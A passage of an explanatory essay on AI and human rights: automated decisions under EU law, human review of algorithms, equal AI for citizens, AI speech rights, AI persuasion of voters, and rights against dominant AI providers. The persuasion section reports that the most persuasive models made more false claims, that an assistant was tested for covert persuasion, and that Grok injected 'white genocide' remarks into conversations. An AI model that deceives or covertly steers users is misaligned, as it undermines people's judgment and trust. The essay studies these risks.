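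The *SCHUFA* ruling should also apply to a welfare office that buys risk scores from a contractor, but someone would have to prove that its officials rely heavily on the scores. An office could avoid the ruling by telling its staff to judge cases independently, whether or not they do.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 had not changed by early December 2026, but the EU was negotiating changes to it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions that allow them. It would also let a company automate a decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

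EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the first change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The three conditions would be the same as the old exceptions, so this change matters less than it may seem, though a court might read the conditions more generously. The second change would matter more in practice. A customer can now argue that automating a loan decision was not necessary, because bank staff made such decisions for decades. Under the proposal she would lose that argument, although she could still ask for a human to step in afterwards.

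The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition in principle. The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, at first seemed to drop the proposed rewrite of Article 22, a move EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The May draft in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) takes up the article again, and appears to restore the words "right not to be subject" but keep the looser rule on contracts.

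EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has adopted its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl expects Parliament to do so in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

### Shany's right to a human

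Shany's proposed right to a human decision would cover decisions with significant consequences, such as those on immigration status, welfare benefits, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not trivial matters like the content of a social media feed. In line with *SCHUFA*, it would also cover recommendations that officials routinely follow.

He pairs it with a right to human interaction in sensitive settings, such as those between teacher and pupil, doctor and patient, or welfare officer and claimant. A patient with no complaint about her diagnosis could still object to learning it from a machine.

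Neither right would bar governments from using AI. Officials could use an AI system as long as they exercised real oversight, or the system could decide alone if people had an effective appeal to a human who could reconsider the case. Tax offices could calculate rates and cities could issue parking tickets automatically, because people reasonably expect automation there, but anyone affected would still need a way to challenge mistakes.

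Shany thinks the starting point should be to respect, as far as possible, a person's choice to opt out of automated decisions. He gives consent less weight than the GDPR does. Consent would not be enough in criminal cases or life-and-death medical decisions, and it would count for little wherever an automated decision could cause serious harm, because a company or office can use AI to manipulate people into agreeing. In other cases, people who clearly prefer a decision by a machine should get one when possible.

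Because an appeal can satisfy the right to a human, many offices would provide a human only on appeal. This is much cheaper than involving a human in every decision, but it leaves out people who don't appeal. Hundreds of thousands of Australians paid Robodebt demands, and many of them probably assumed that the government had calculated their debts correctly.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

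Shany's reasons for the right to a human concern accuracy, accountability and dignity. These are hard to tell apart when software is worse than officials, because a bad system fails on all three. A case where the software makes fewer mistakes than officials is a better test of them.

Algorithms may make better bail decisions than judges. A team led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg trained an algorithm on about 750,000 New York City defendants to predict which of them would miss court if released. In a 2018 paper, the team estimated that the algorithm could have cut pretrial misconduct by up to 25% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing misconduct. These figures come from a simulation, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

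If the estimate is right, accuracy is a reason to use the algorithm. A human decision is worse for a defendant whom the judge would wrongly jail. Accuracy is also a reason to allow appeals, because a system that is better on average can still be wrong about unusual people. For example, a man may have missed a court date because his mother died that morning, but the algorithm's data would include only the absence.

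Accountability is a stronger reason to involve a human. A judge must give reasons and can be questioned about them, while an algorithm cannot be held responsible. But accountability does not require a human to make every decision. Italy's 2025 AI law, for example, lets public bodies use AI but leaves final responsibility with the official. Publishing a system's error rates and letting courts suspend it may achieve more than having a judge sign each order. Robodebt also had many responsible officials, including lawyers who had warned in 2014 that the averaging had no legal basis, but nobody had both the power and the will to stop it.

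The dignity argument for a human decision-maker applies however accurate the machine is. Shany argues that an algorithm reduces a person to a set of data, and that it may be humiliating to be subject to a machine's authority without any real part in decisions about one's own life. This argument is hard to refute, but people differ over what humiliates them. A claimant who has had to explain a miscarriage to a bored clerk may prefer a form. A judge who spends two minutes on a case may also reduce the defendant to a set of data.

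The dignity argument supports a right to be heard more clearly than a right to a human decision. This becomes a practical problem under Shany's rule on consent, because a defendant could not choose a decision by the algorithm alone, even if he knew that it would release him and that the judge probably would not.

One way to reconcile the three reasons is to let software grant requests but require a human to refuse them. An algorithm could release a defendant, but only a judge could jail him. A welfare office could use software to approve claims in seconds, which would give its staff more time for the claims the software didn't approve. The public would pay for wrong approvals, so the office would need to audit a sample of them. The arrangement depends on whether people review the refusals carefully or approve them automatically.

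### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that a risk model selected applicants for manual review, but the officials who reviewed them got no information about why the model had given them high scores. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories, and staff changed the result in fewer than 1% of cases. Staff probably had little time or reason to disagree, though the software could also have been excellent.

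Experiments can separate the two explanations, because the researchers decide when the machine is wrong:

- In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the least experienced group's ratings were correct. When it was wrong, only about 20% were. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.
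- Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants, whom the researchers tested shortly after the childcare scandal, showed no such pattern.
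- The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

The Dutch result suggests that people are not especially prone to follow advice from machines, but in the other two experiments reviewers often accepted bad advice. This is not surprising, because a reviewer who could easily spot the errors would have little need for the system.

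Reviewers can also reject good advice. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When judges overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% did better. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually lowered performance. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that it is probably better than the person more often now.

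It therefore matters which cases the human sees. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, while officials working alone would get 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions he sees but wrongly overturns 4% of the right ones.

| Arrangement | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | – | – | 100 |
| System alone | – | – | 50 |
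| Human reviews all 1,000 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Human hears 100 appeals, 40 of them from people the system wronged | 24 | About 2 | About 28 |

Having a person review every decision makes the results slightly worse, because most of the decisions are already right and the reviewer wrongly changes some of them. Reviewing only appealed decisions nearly halves the mistakes, because people who know their own circumstances have picked out the decisions likely to be wrong. This advantage disappears if wronged people do not appeal, so it depends on telling people about the decision and the reasons for it. The reviewer also needs time, the whole file and permission to disagree with the automated decision, and a law that only requires "human oversight" does not secure these.

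### Equal AI for the citizen

Amodei proposes a different protection in his June 2026 essay on AI policy. He argues that any person or organisation facing adverse government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI "at least as capable" as the AI the government may use in that action. He suggests that the United States could base this on due process, the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer, or the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

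Amodei's idea is more ambitious than the existing right to a lawyer. Since *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), states have had to provide a lawyer to people who face serious criminal charges and cannot afford one. This duty does not cover most civil matters, including tax audits and benefit hearings. It also guarantees only competent help, so a public defender may have far less money and staff than the prosecutor. Amodei's standard is equality with the government, and it would apply well beyond the criminal courts.

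*Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) may be a closer precedent. The Supreme Court held that due process can require a state to give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist when his sanity is in dispute. The Court spoke of the basic tools of an adequate defence but did not promise everything a rich defendant could buy. Outside criminal cases, the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* is the most promising route, because AI could make an extra safeguard very cheap.

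Suppose the US tax agency uses AI to read a self-employed caterer's bank records. It finds $40,000 in deposits that he did not declare, and proposes $10,000 in tax and a $2,000 penalty. He has 30 days to reply. Most of the money was a loan from his brother and transfers between his own accounts, but he has never had to prove this. Equal help would require several things:

- **The same model.** Assume that his AI reads 1,000 pages of records 20 times over, or about 14 million tokens, at $10 per million, and writes 200,000 tokens at $50 per million. That costs $150. For half a million audits a year, roughly the recent American total, it would cost $75 million. Ten hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour for each taxpayer would cost $1.5 billion.
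- **The same effort.** If the agency spends $10,000 running the model on his case and he gets $150 worth, the two sides are not equal. The rule would have to cover how much computing each side may use.
- **The same file.** His AI cannot answer a calculation it has not seen. The agency could keep its method of choosing whom to audit secret, so that people cannot learn to avoid audits, but it would have to disclose everything behind the $12,000.
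- **Secrecy.** He must be able to tell the AI about a mistake without the agency reading the conversation. The agency already funds independent legal clinics for low-income taxpayers, and similar bodies could run the service.
- **A human.** Someone has to help people who cannot use the service, and an official has to consider the reply.

At these prices the case for equal help in an audit is strong, because the agency would spend very little compared with the tax at stake and would make fewer wrong demands. Amodei's company sells AI and could profit from such a right, but that does not change the cost comparison. Amodei's wording is harder to apply when the government uses a model too dangerous to release, as it might in a hacking prosecution. The government would then have to give the defendant supervised access or use a weaker model itself. The rule would also do little when an agency sues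 a large technology company, which may already have better AI than the agency.

Capable AI would have helped many of the Australians who received Robodebt letters, since it could have spotted the income averaging from a payslip and the amount of the debt. But the agency would then have faced many more objections and might have used software to answer them. AI as capable as the government's would help people make their case, but they would still need a human with the time and authority to consider it.

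## Political speech, persuasion and lawmaking

An AI model that can generate a taxpayer's arguments to an official can also generate a candidate's arguments to voters, or the text of a bill that the candidate later votes for. When the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, its members could assume that a person was behind every pamphlet, attempt to win a vote and clause of a law. Some American legislators now want to write that assumption into their state constitutions.

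### Minnesota's SF 4114

Minnesota's constitution gives all persons the right to freely speak, write and publish their views, and holds them responsible for abusing it. In March 2026 a group of Democratic and Republican lawmakers proposed adding one sentence, stating that the right "does not apply to artificial intelligence". Their bill, Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026), would have put the amendment to voters that November.

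Erin Maye Quade, a Democratic senator who sponsored Minnesota's proposal to ban free-speech rights for AI agents, argues that the First Amendment protects human beings from punishment for their speech, and that AI programs are only platforms that people build. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) reports her example of a lawsuit against Character.AI. A Florida teenager's family blamed the company's chatbot for his suicide, and the company responded that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Maye Quade does not want Minnesota's constitution to shield a company in that position.

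John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objects that AI is a tool and that the people who make and use it keep their rights. Suppose a woman who writes poor English has a chatbot turn her notes into a letter accusing the governor of corruption. A narrow reading of the amendment would deny free speech rights to the software but not to her, while a broad reading would leave the letter unprotected because a machine wrote it.

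The wording fits the narrow reading better, but under that reading the amendment changes almost nothing, because the right already belongs only to "persons". Courts usually try to give every clause some effect, which could lead a judge to adopt the broad reading.

Either way, the amendment would achieve little. Coleman told The Center Square that a state can protect speech more than the First Amendment does, but not less. The letter-writer would therefore keep her federal protection, and so would Character.AI, which had relied on the First Amendment, not a state constitution. The federal judge in the Florida case let the lawsuit continue, writing that she was not prepared at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. The parties later settled.

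The right to receive speech can protect words whose source has no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights. A clearer amendment would provide that an AI system cannot hold the right to free speech, and that people keep theirs when they use one.

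SF 4114 went to the Senate's judiciary committee and appears to have stopped there, unamended. The election it was written for has passed, and a new Legislature meets in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Move to Amend, which campaigns to end constitutional rights for corporations, argues in its *Statement on Personhood for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that constitutional rights are instruments of power because they block regulation. Since corporations make and own AI, the group says, giving AI rights would in practice give corporations more rights. It adds that companies can get much the same result without a ruling on AI personhood by arguing that rules on a chatbot's output violate their own freedom of speech.

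The Florida case supports the second argument. Coleman and Move to Amend agree that AI is a tool, but disagree about whether its corporate makers should have speech rights. Removing those rights from all corporations would be drastic, because most newspapers are corporations too. Supporters could answer that freedom of the press covers newspapers separately, but a judge would then have to decide whether a chatbot company counts as the press. Move to Amend's argument about ownership also would not settle what people would owe an AI system that could suffer, if one ever existed.

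### How far AI can move voters

Two research teams published large experiments on political persuasion in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models, each instructed to argue for one side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants in both studies rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

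Three follow-up studies appeared in 2026. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed a real petition with their name and email address. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an assistant that people used every week could secretly persuade them.

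| Experiment | People | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy issues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | For one model, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month |
| US presidential election | About 2,300 | About 4 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters, 1.5 towards Trump among likely Harris voters | About a third remained after more than a month |
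| Canadian and Polish elections | About 3,600 | About 10 points among the other side's voters | About a third remained after more than a month |
| AI against expert humans, 2026 | 2,782 who took part again later | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points for AI after 5–10 months, none detectable for humans |
| Petitions, 2026 | 14,779 | 13 to 20 points more people signed | Not reported |
| Assistant in everyday use, 2026 | 3,160 | 1 point after eight weeks of hidden persuasion, 21 after one open conversation | Not reported |

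The first four rows give points on the 0 to 100 scale, and the last two give the change in the share of people who signed or who supported a policy.

The models persuaded people mostly by making many checkable claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point in the 2025 British experiments. AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited it to a person's writing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

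The most persuasive models were also often the least accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Across the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more convincing, which suggests that lies are not what persuades people. David Rand, a senior author on both December papers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that has to keep producing facts will run out of good ones.

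Listeners rarely notice false claims. In the experiment with debaters, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. In the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that this happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

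Most of these experiments exposed paid participants to a political argument. Velez and colleagues instead gave people a general assistant that argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. After five weeks, only a third of users had come across such an argument. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of users still never came across one. Support for universal basic income changed by one point, which was too small to distinguish from chance, although a more sensitive measure found a slight effect.

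Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If 40% of voters use the same assistant and hidden persuasion adds one point to a candidate's support among them, her share of the vote rises by 0.4 points and her lead by 0.8, which is more than the margin in Georgia in the 2020 US presidential election. But the effect may be smaller in a presidential race, because many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, while presidential preferences are harder to change. Even open argument moved American voters by only a few points.

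Getting supporters to act may be easier than converting opponents. In the petition experiments, AI mostly increased signing among people who already sympathised with the cause, and the methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. A campaign could therefore gain more by using AI to raise turnout among its supporters, which is a normal and legitimate part of politics.

### Persuasion and manipulation

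Persuasion is legitimate when it gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves. Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgment, for example by deceiving them, hiding something that would change how they took the message, or exploiting a weakness such as panic or grief. Some philosophers define manipulation more narrowly as hidden influence, which leaves out a chatbot that openly tells a lonely user it will be heartbroken if he votes for the other party.

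The two treatments in the everyday-use experiment illustrate the difference between persuasion and manipulation. The open conversation was persuasion because participants could see that the chatbot was arguing with them, and it moved support for basic income by 21 points. The hidden campaign was manipulation because users thought the assistant was neutral and had no reason to treat its remarks on basic income as advocacy. It moved support by about one point, so the size of an effect is a poor guide to whether it is manipulation.

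Selective argument is a harder case. Rand notes in AIhub that accurate claims can still mislead by omission. Trial lawyers and party canvassers leave things out all the time, which is acceptable mainly because everyone knows which side they are on. It would be deceptive for an assistant that presents itself as impartial to do the same.

Persuasion by sheer volume of claims is even harder to judge. Nobody can check 37 claims during a short conversation, so even an open and honest chatbot may overwhelm a person's judgment. But the person can stop, look things up and come back the next day, and long books full of facts have always given readers more claims than they could check as they read. Calling this manipulation would go too far unless the chatbot also pressed the person to decide before they had time to think. A company would be more clearly at fault if it trained a model to be more persuasive,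 knowing that the model would become less accurate.

### A right against manipulation and freedom of speech

Shany's proposed right would protect people from algorithmic manipulation in politics as well as in shopping. Existing law already gives voters some of this protection. The UN Human Rights Committee's 1996 comment on the right to vote says that voters should be able to form opinions independently, free of "manipulative interference of any kind". Freedom of thought is also relevant, although it protects less against private persuaders.

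A vague ban on manipulation is more dangerous in politics than in advertising, because the officials who enforce it may be the people the speech criticises. Suppose that, a month before an election, an opposition party's chatbot tells pensioners that the government plans to cut their pensions, a fair inference from a leaked budget. Because the chatbot targets frightened people and appeals to their emotions, a regulator loyal to the government could call it manipulation and shut it down.

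American courts would probably strike down a general ban on political persuasion by AI. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects some deliberate lies, including a man's false claim to have won the Medal of Honor. A federal judge later blocked a California law against AI-generated deepfakes in elections on First Amendment grounds, as MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* notes. Under the human rights treaties, a government could limit such persuasion if the limit passed the proportionality test. A general ban would be hard to justify as necessary, which the test requires, because it would also silence small charities and campaigns that cannot afford canvassers.

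The EU's AI Act avoids some of this vagueness by naming techniques. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive methods to distort people's behaviour, but only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A system that shifted opinion by one point across millions of users might fall outside the ban, because it is hard to show that any one of them suffered harm.

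A rule against concealment would fit politics better. The law could forbid a company that offers a general assistant from instructing or training it to push users towards a political position without telling them. The company could still argue for that position openly, so this would not suppress any opinion. The rule would also have a better chance in American courts. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, rules requiring sponsors of political advertisements to identify themselves.

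Enforcement would be difficult. In May 2025 users quickly noticed when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball. But a subtler instruction might go unnoticed for years, and a bias from training leaves no written instruction to find. Regulators would need to see an assistant's instructions and training goals, and independent testers would have to compare how it treats each side.

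Disclosure would not make people immune to persuasion either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. That is not a serious objection to the rule, because its purpose is to let people know that someone is trying to persuade them, and they may still find the argument convincing. The rule would do nothing about false claims made openly, but a government that judged the truth of political arguments would bring back the problem of the pension chatbot. Independent tests of each model's accuracy would help voters without giving officials that power.

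### Laws written with AI

In December 2026 Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, announced a constitutional amendment to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that Krell planned to introduce it on 7 December. It would need a two-thirds vote in both houses and then voter approval. Lawmakers could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation, but Krell did not explain who would determine this or how.

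Lawmakers already draft with AI. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in Arizona, used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes, and Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress from California, used it for parts of a federal bill. The difficulty with Krell's distinction becomes clearer with a legislator who wants to help tenants:

- **She makes the choices.** She decides that landlords must return deposits within 21 days, has AI write the clause, and then corrects it. AI has assisted her.
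- **AI makes the choices.** She asks for a bill that would help tenants. The model picks the 21 days, the penalty and an exemption for small landlords, and she introduces the bill after skimming it. Both houses pass it and the governor signs.
- **AI casts the vote.** She tells her staff to record whatever vote the model recommends on every bill. AI has replaced her, even though her colleagues still decide for themselves.

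Krell's amendment would cause trouble in the second case, where the model made the policy choices but dozens of elected legislators then voted for them. If that counts as replacement, a landlord sued for keeping a deposit could demand the legislator's chat records and try to have the law thrown out years after tenants began to rely on it. If it does not, the amendment hardly limits drafting. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that a rule like this needs to be precise about what people may not use and who it applies to.

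The amendment would also treat AI more strictly than lobbyists, who often write bills that legislators introduce with few changes. A law written by a landlords' association would be valid even if no legislator read it, while a law written by AI might be invalid even if a committee debated it for a month. Lobbyists are human, but nobody elected them, and they work for people with an interest in the result. Either law is legitimate because elected people chose it and voters can remove them for it.

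A narrower amendment could protect that more reliably by requiring members to cast their own votes and forbidding them to delegate any vote to software. This would deal with the third case and be fairly easy to check. For the second case, legislators could disclose who or what drafted each bill, whether AI or a lobbyist. A member who failed to disclose this could be penalized without invalidating the law.

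These rules would not make anyone think carefully. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries that legislators who rely heavily on AI will stop working through problems themselves, though he also thinks it could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. Having enough time to read a bill may matter more than who or what wrote it. California already requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before a vote. A 1,000-page bill of 300,000 words takes about 20 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three such bills at once would take about 60 hours, more than a member could realistically fit into that period. Longer waiting periods for longer bills would protect human judgment.

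Fake comments also threaten the public's part in lawmaking. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, and received about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted using software that invented names. AI can now make each fake letter different and plausible. Ignoring all written comments would shut out the real ones, and demanding proof of identity may frighten off people with good reason to stay anonymous. Officials could instead ask for proof that each sender is a different real person without learning the sender's name, and judge comments by their evidence rather than their number.

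## Rights against private companies

The First Amendment protects Character.AI from the government but gives the company's users almost no protection from Character.AI. Most rights in constitutions and treaties work this way.

Human rights treaties mainly bind states. One reason is that only a state can lawfully imprison people, tax them or send them to war. Another is that private parties have rights of their own. A city may not ban atheists from its park, but a woman may leave them off her wedding guest list. The state must still protect people from one another, for instance by making assault a crime. Under the treaties, someone mistreated by a company can therefore usually complain only that the state failed to pass or enforce a law against the mistreatment.

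These reasons are less convincing when a company is as hard to avoid as a government. Suppose a newspaper uses a dominant AI provider's models to search leaked documents and translate interviews, and many readers find its articles through the same provider's assistant. The newspaper reports that the provider hid a safety problem. The next morning, the provider closes the newspaper's account and stops the assistant from citing its articles, giving "a breach of our terms" as the only explanation.

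### State action in the United States

Under the state action doctrine, American constitutional rights bind the government and, with few exceptions, not private parties. The most promising exception for the newspaper comes from Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama. A shipbuilding company owned the whole town, including its streets, sewers and shops, and paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature near the post office without the company's permission. The deputy arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted her of trespassing.

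In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to three. Alabama had argued that the company could control the town as a homeowner controls guests. Justice Hugo Black answered that the more an owner opens his property to the public for his own advantage, the more the rights of the people who use it limit his own. He added that residents of Chickasaw had to make decisions as citizens and needed uncensored information to do so.

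Black's reasoning could cover a shopping centre or an AI assistant. The Court extended it to a shopping centre in 1968 but had abandoned that extension by 1976.

The modern rule comes from a dispute over cable television. New York City had chosen a private non-profit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network, to run channels that had to air the public's programmes on a first-come, first-served basis. The network aired a film by DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez that criticised it, and later suspended them both. They said it was punishing them for their views, while the network cited a physical altercation and its rules against harassment. In 2019 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not bind the network.

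The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), sets out three ways in which a private body can become a state actor. The newspaper would probably fail on all of them:

- **Compulsion.** The government forced the company to act. Nothing suggests that here.
- **Entwinement.** The government and the company carry out the activity together. Selling AI to the army would not be enough, because the government has no part in choosing the provider's other customers.
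- **Public function.** The company exercises a power that governments have traditionally and exclusively held. The Court has accepted little beyond running elections and running a town. Private and public bodies had both run access channels, so the network failed this test, and no government has traditionally run an AI assistant.

The result would be different if a White House official had threatened to cancel the provider's contracts unless it dropped the newspaper. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. The newspaper could sue the official, but it would need evidence of the threat. The Harvard comment argues that pressure on intermediaries is now the main way governments restrict speech online, and that a broad reading of the 2019 ruling would exempt much of this pressure from constitutional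 limits.

The law professor Genevieve Lakier makes a different criticism in an essay also titled *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*. The majority wanted to protect owners' freedom to shape the forums they create, but under New York law the cable company had no such freedom over these channels. Her criticism is persuasive about cable television but does not help the newspaper much, because an AI provider does have that freedom. Treating the provider as the state might also force it to produce racist propaganda for anyone who asked, as long as it was legal, because the government may not discriminate by viewpoint.

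### Horizontal effect in Germany

German courts apply fundamental rights between private parties, a doctrine lawyers call horizontal effect. It goes back to a dispute over a 1950 film by Veit Harlan, who had directed *Jud Süss*, a notorious antisemitic film of the Nazi period. Erich Lüth, who ran Hamburg's press office but was speaking in a private capacity, urged film distributors to boycott the new film. A Hamburg court ordered him to stop or face a fine or imprisonment, applying a civil code rule against causing harm in ways that offend public policy.

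Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1958) reversed the Hamburg court's order because the judges had ignored freedom of expression. It held that fundamental rights are mainly defences against the state, but also express values that apply to all areas of law. Judges must therefore interpret vague rules of private law in light of those values. The constitution binds the judge, and so affects private parties indirectly, through the judge's interpretation of ordinary law.

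The US Supreme Court had come close to this idea in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), when it held that a court's enforcement of a contract barring Black buyers from a house was state action. Almost any private dispute can end in a court order, so this reasoning could have made every contract a constitutional matter, and American courts have rarely extended it. German courts instead limit the consequences by varying how much weight they give the right.

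The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018) shows how the weighing works. In 2006 police detained about 50 people, including a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich fan, after fights at a match in Duisburg. Prosecutors opened an investigation, and the Duisburg club banned the fan from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. When the prosecutors dropped the case, the club kept the ban in place without hearing him. He claimed the ban was arbitrary.

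The court held that private parties have no general duty to treat people equally, but that one can arise when an organiser opens an event to everyone and exclusion seriously limits a person's ability to take part in social life. It added that a monopoly or a position of structural advantage might also create this duty. An organiser with this duty needs a factual reason to exclude someone, must in principle hear the person first, and must give reasons on request. The fan lost because a well-founded fear of future trouble counted as a factual reason, even without proof of a crime.

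Two later cases are closer to the newspaper's. Facebook disabled the page of a far-right party after it posted about asylum seekers, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2019) ordered Facebook to restore the page until the European elections were over. The court found that silencing the party during a campaign would do more harm than restoring the page for a few days, but it did not decide how far the right to equality binds social networks. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on the cases of two users whose posts about migrants Facebook had deleted. *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective* (Etteldorf, 2021) reports that the judges allowed Facebook to ban speech that the criminal law permits, but found its terms invalid because they did not guarantee users notice, reasons and a chance to reply.

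The duty does not always apply to companies and clubs. In a case about a small amateur sports club that had expelled a member over his politics, the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) noted that the club had no monopoly and that membership was not a major part of participating in social life.

In Germany the newspaper would therefore have a reasonable case, because it could argue that the provider is dominant, sells to anyone, and has cut off a major route to readers. The provider would probably have to say which term the newspaper broke and consider its answer. If the newspaper had resold its access in bulk, it would lose, as the fan did. If the provider acted only because of the article, it would struggle to defend the decision. The newspaper's claim to be cited by the assistant is less certain, since the courts have not settled whether a company must mention someone as well as serve them.

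### The layers of control

The harm to the newspaper depends on where in the supply of AI a company cuts it off.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the newspaper would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC had about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and Nvidia leads in AI processors | Nothing directly, but its suppliers depend on these firms |
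| Cloud | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% (third quarter of 2026) | Its website and archive, until it moves them |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and makers of models that anyone can download | Its research tools, probably for a few days |
| Distribution | Google had about 90% of web searches in 2025, and a few companies run the most popular assistants | Readers who never learn that the article exists |

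*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from Synergy Research Group. Worldwide cloud spending reached $168 billion that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon's share fell by three points, while Google's rose by three. SpaceX, which had bought the AI company xAI, entered the top ten with 3%, and Anthropic entered with 2%.

The cloud services market is only moderately concentrated by a common measure. Regulators square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Cloud services score a little under 1,400, and American regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

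The score is a poor measure of the newspaper's position. The newspaper could replace a model in days, but if its readers rely on one assistant, it cannot switch them to another. Companies also operate in several layers. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains models and owns a search engine, so someone who leaves a Google product may switch to one that still runs on Google's cloud.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), which examines fundamental rights in the EU, argues that concentration lets companies govern privately, because their contracts and technical choices set conditions that other people cannot negotiate. University researchers without enough computing power, for example, cannot check companies' claims about the most advanced models. Data centres have also delayed new housing in parts of London by competing for grid capacity, and have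 drawn on scarce water in Chile.

Marciniak insists that concentration is not in itself a violation of human rights, since large companies can also provide reliable services and make good tools widely available. The risk is greatest when four conditions coincide:

- the service is important to economic or social life;
- the provider is hard to replace;
- its decisions are opaque;
- no effective review is available.

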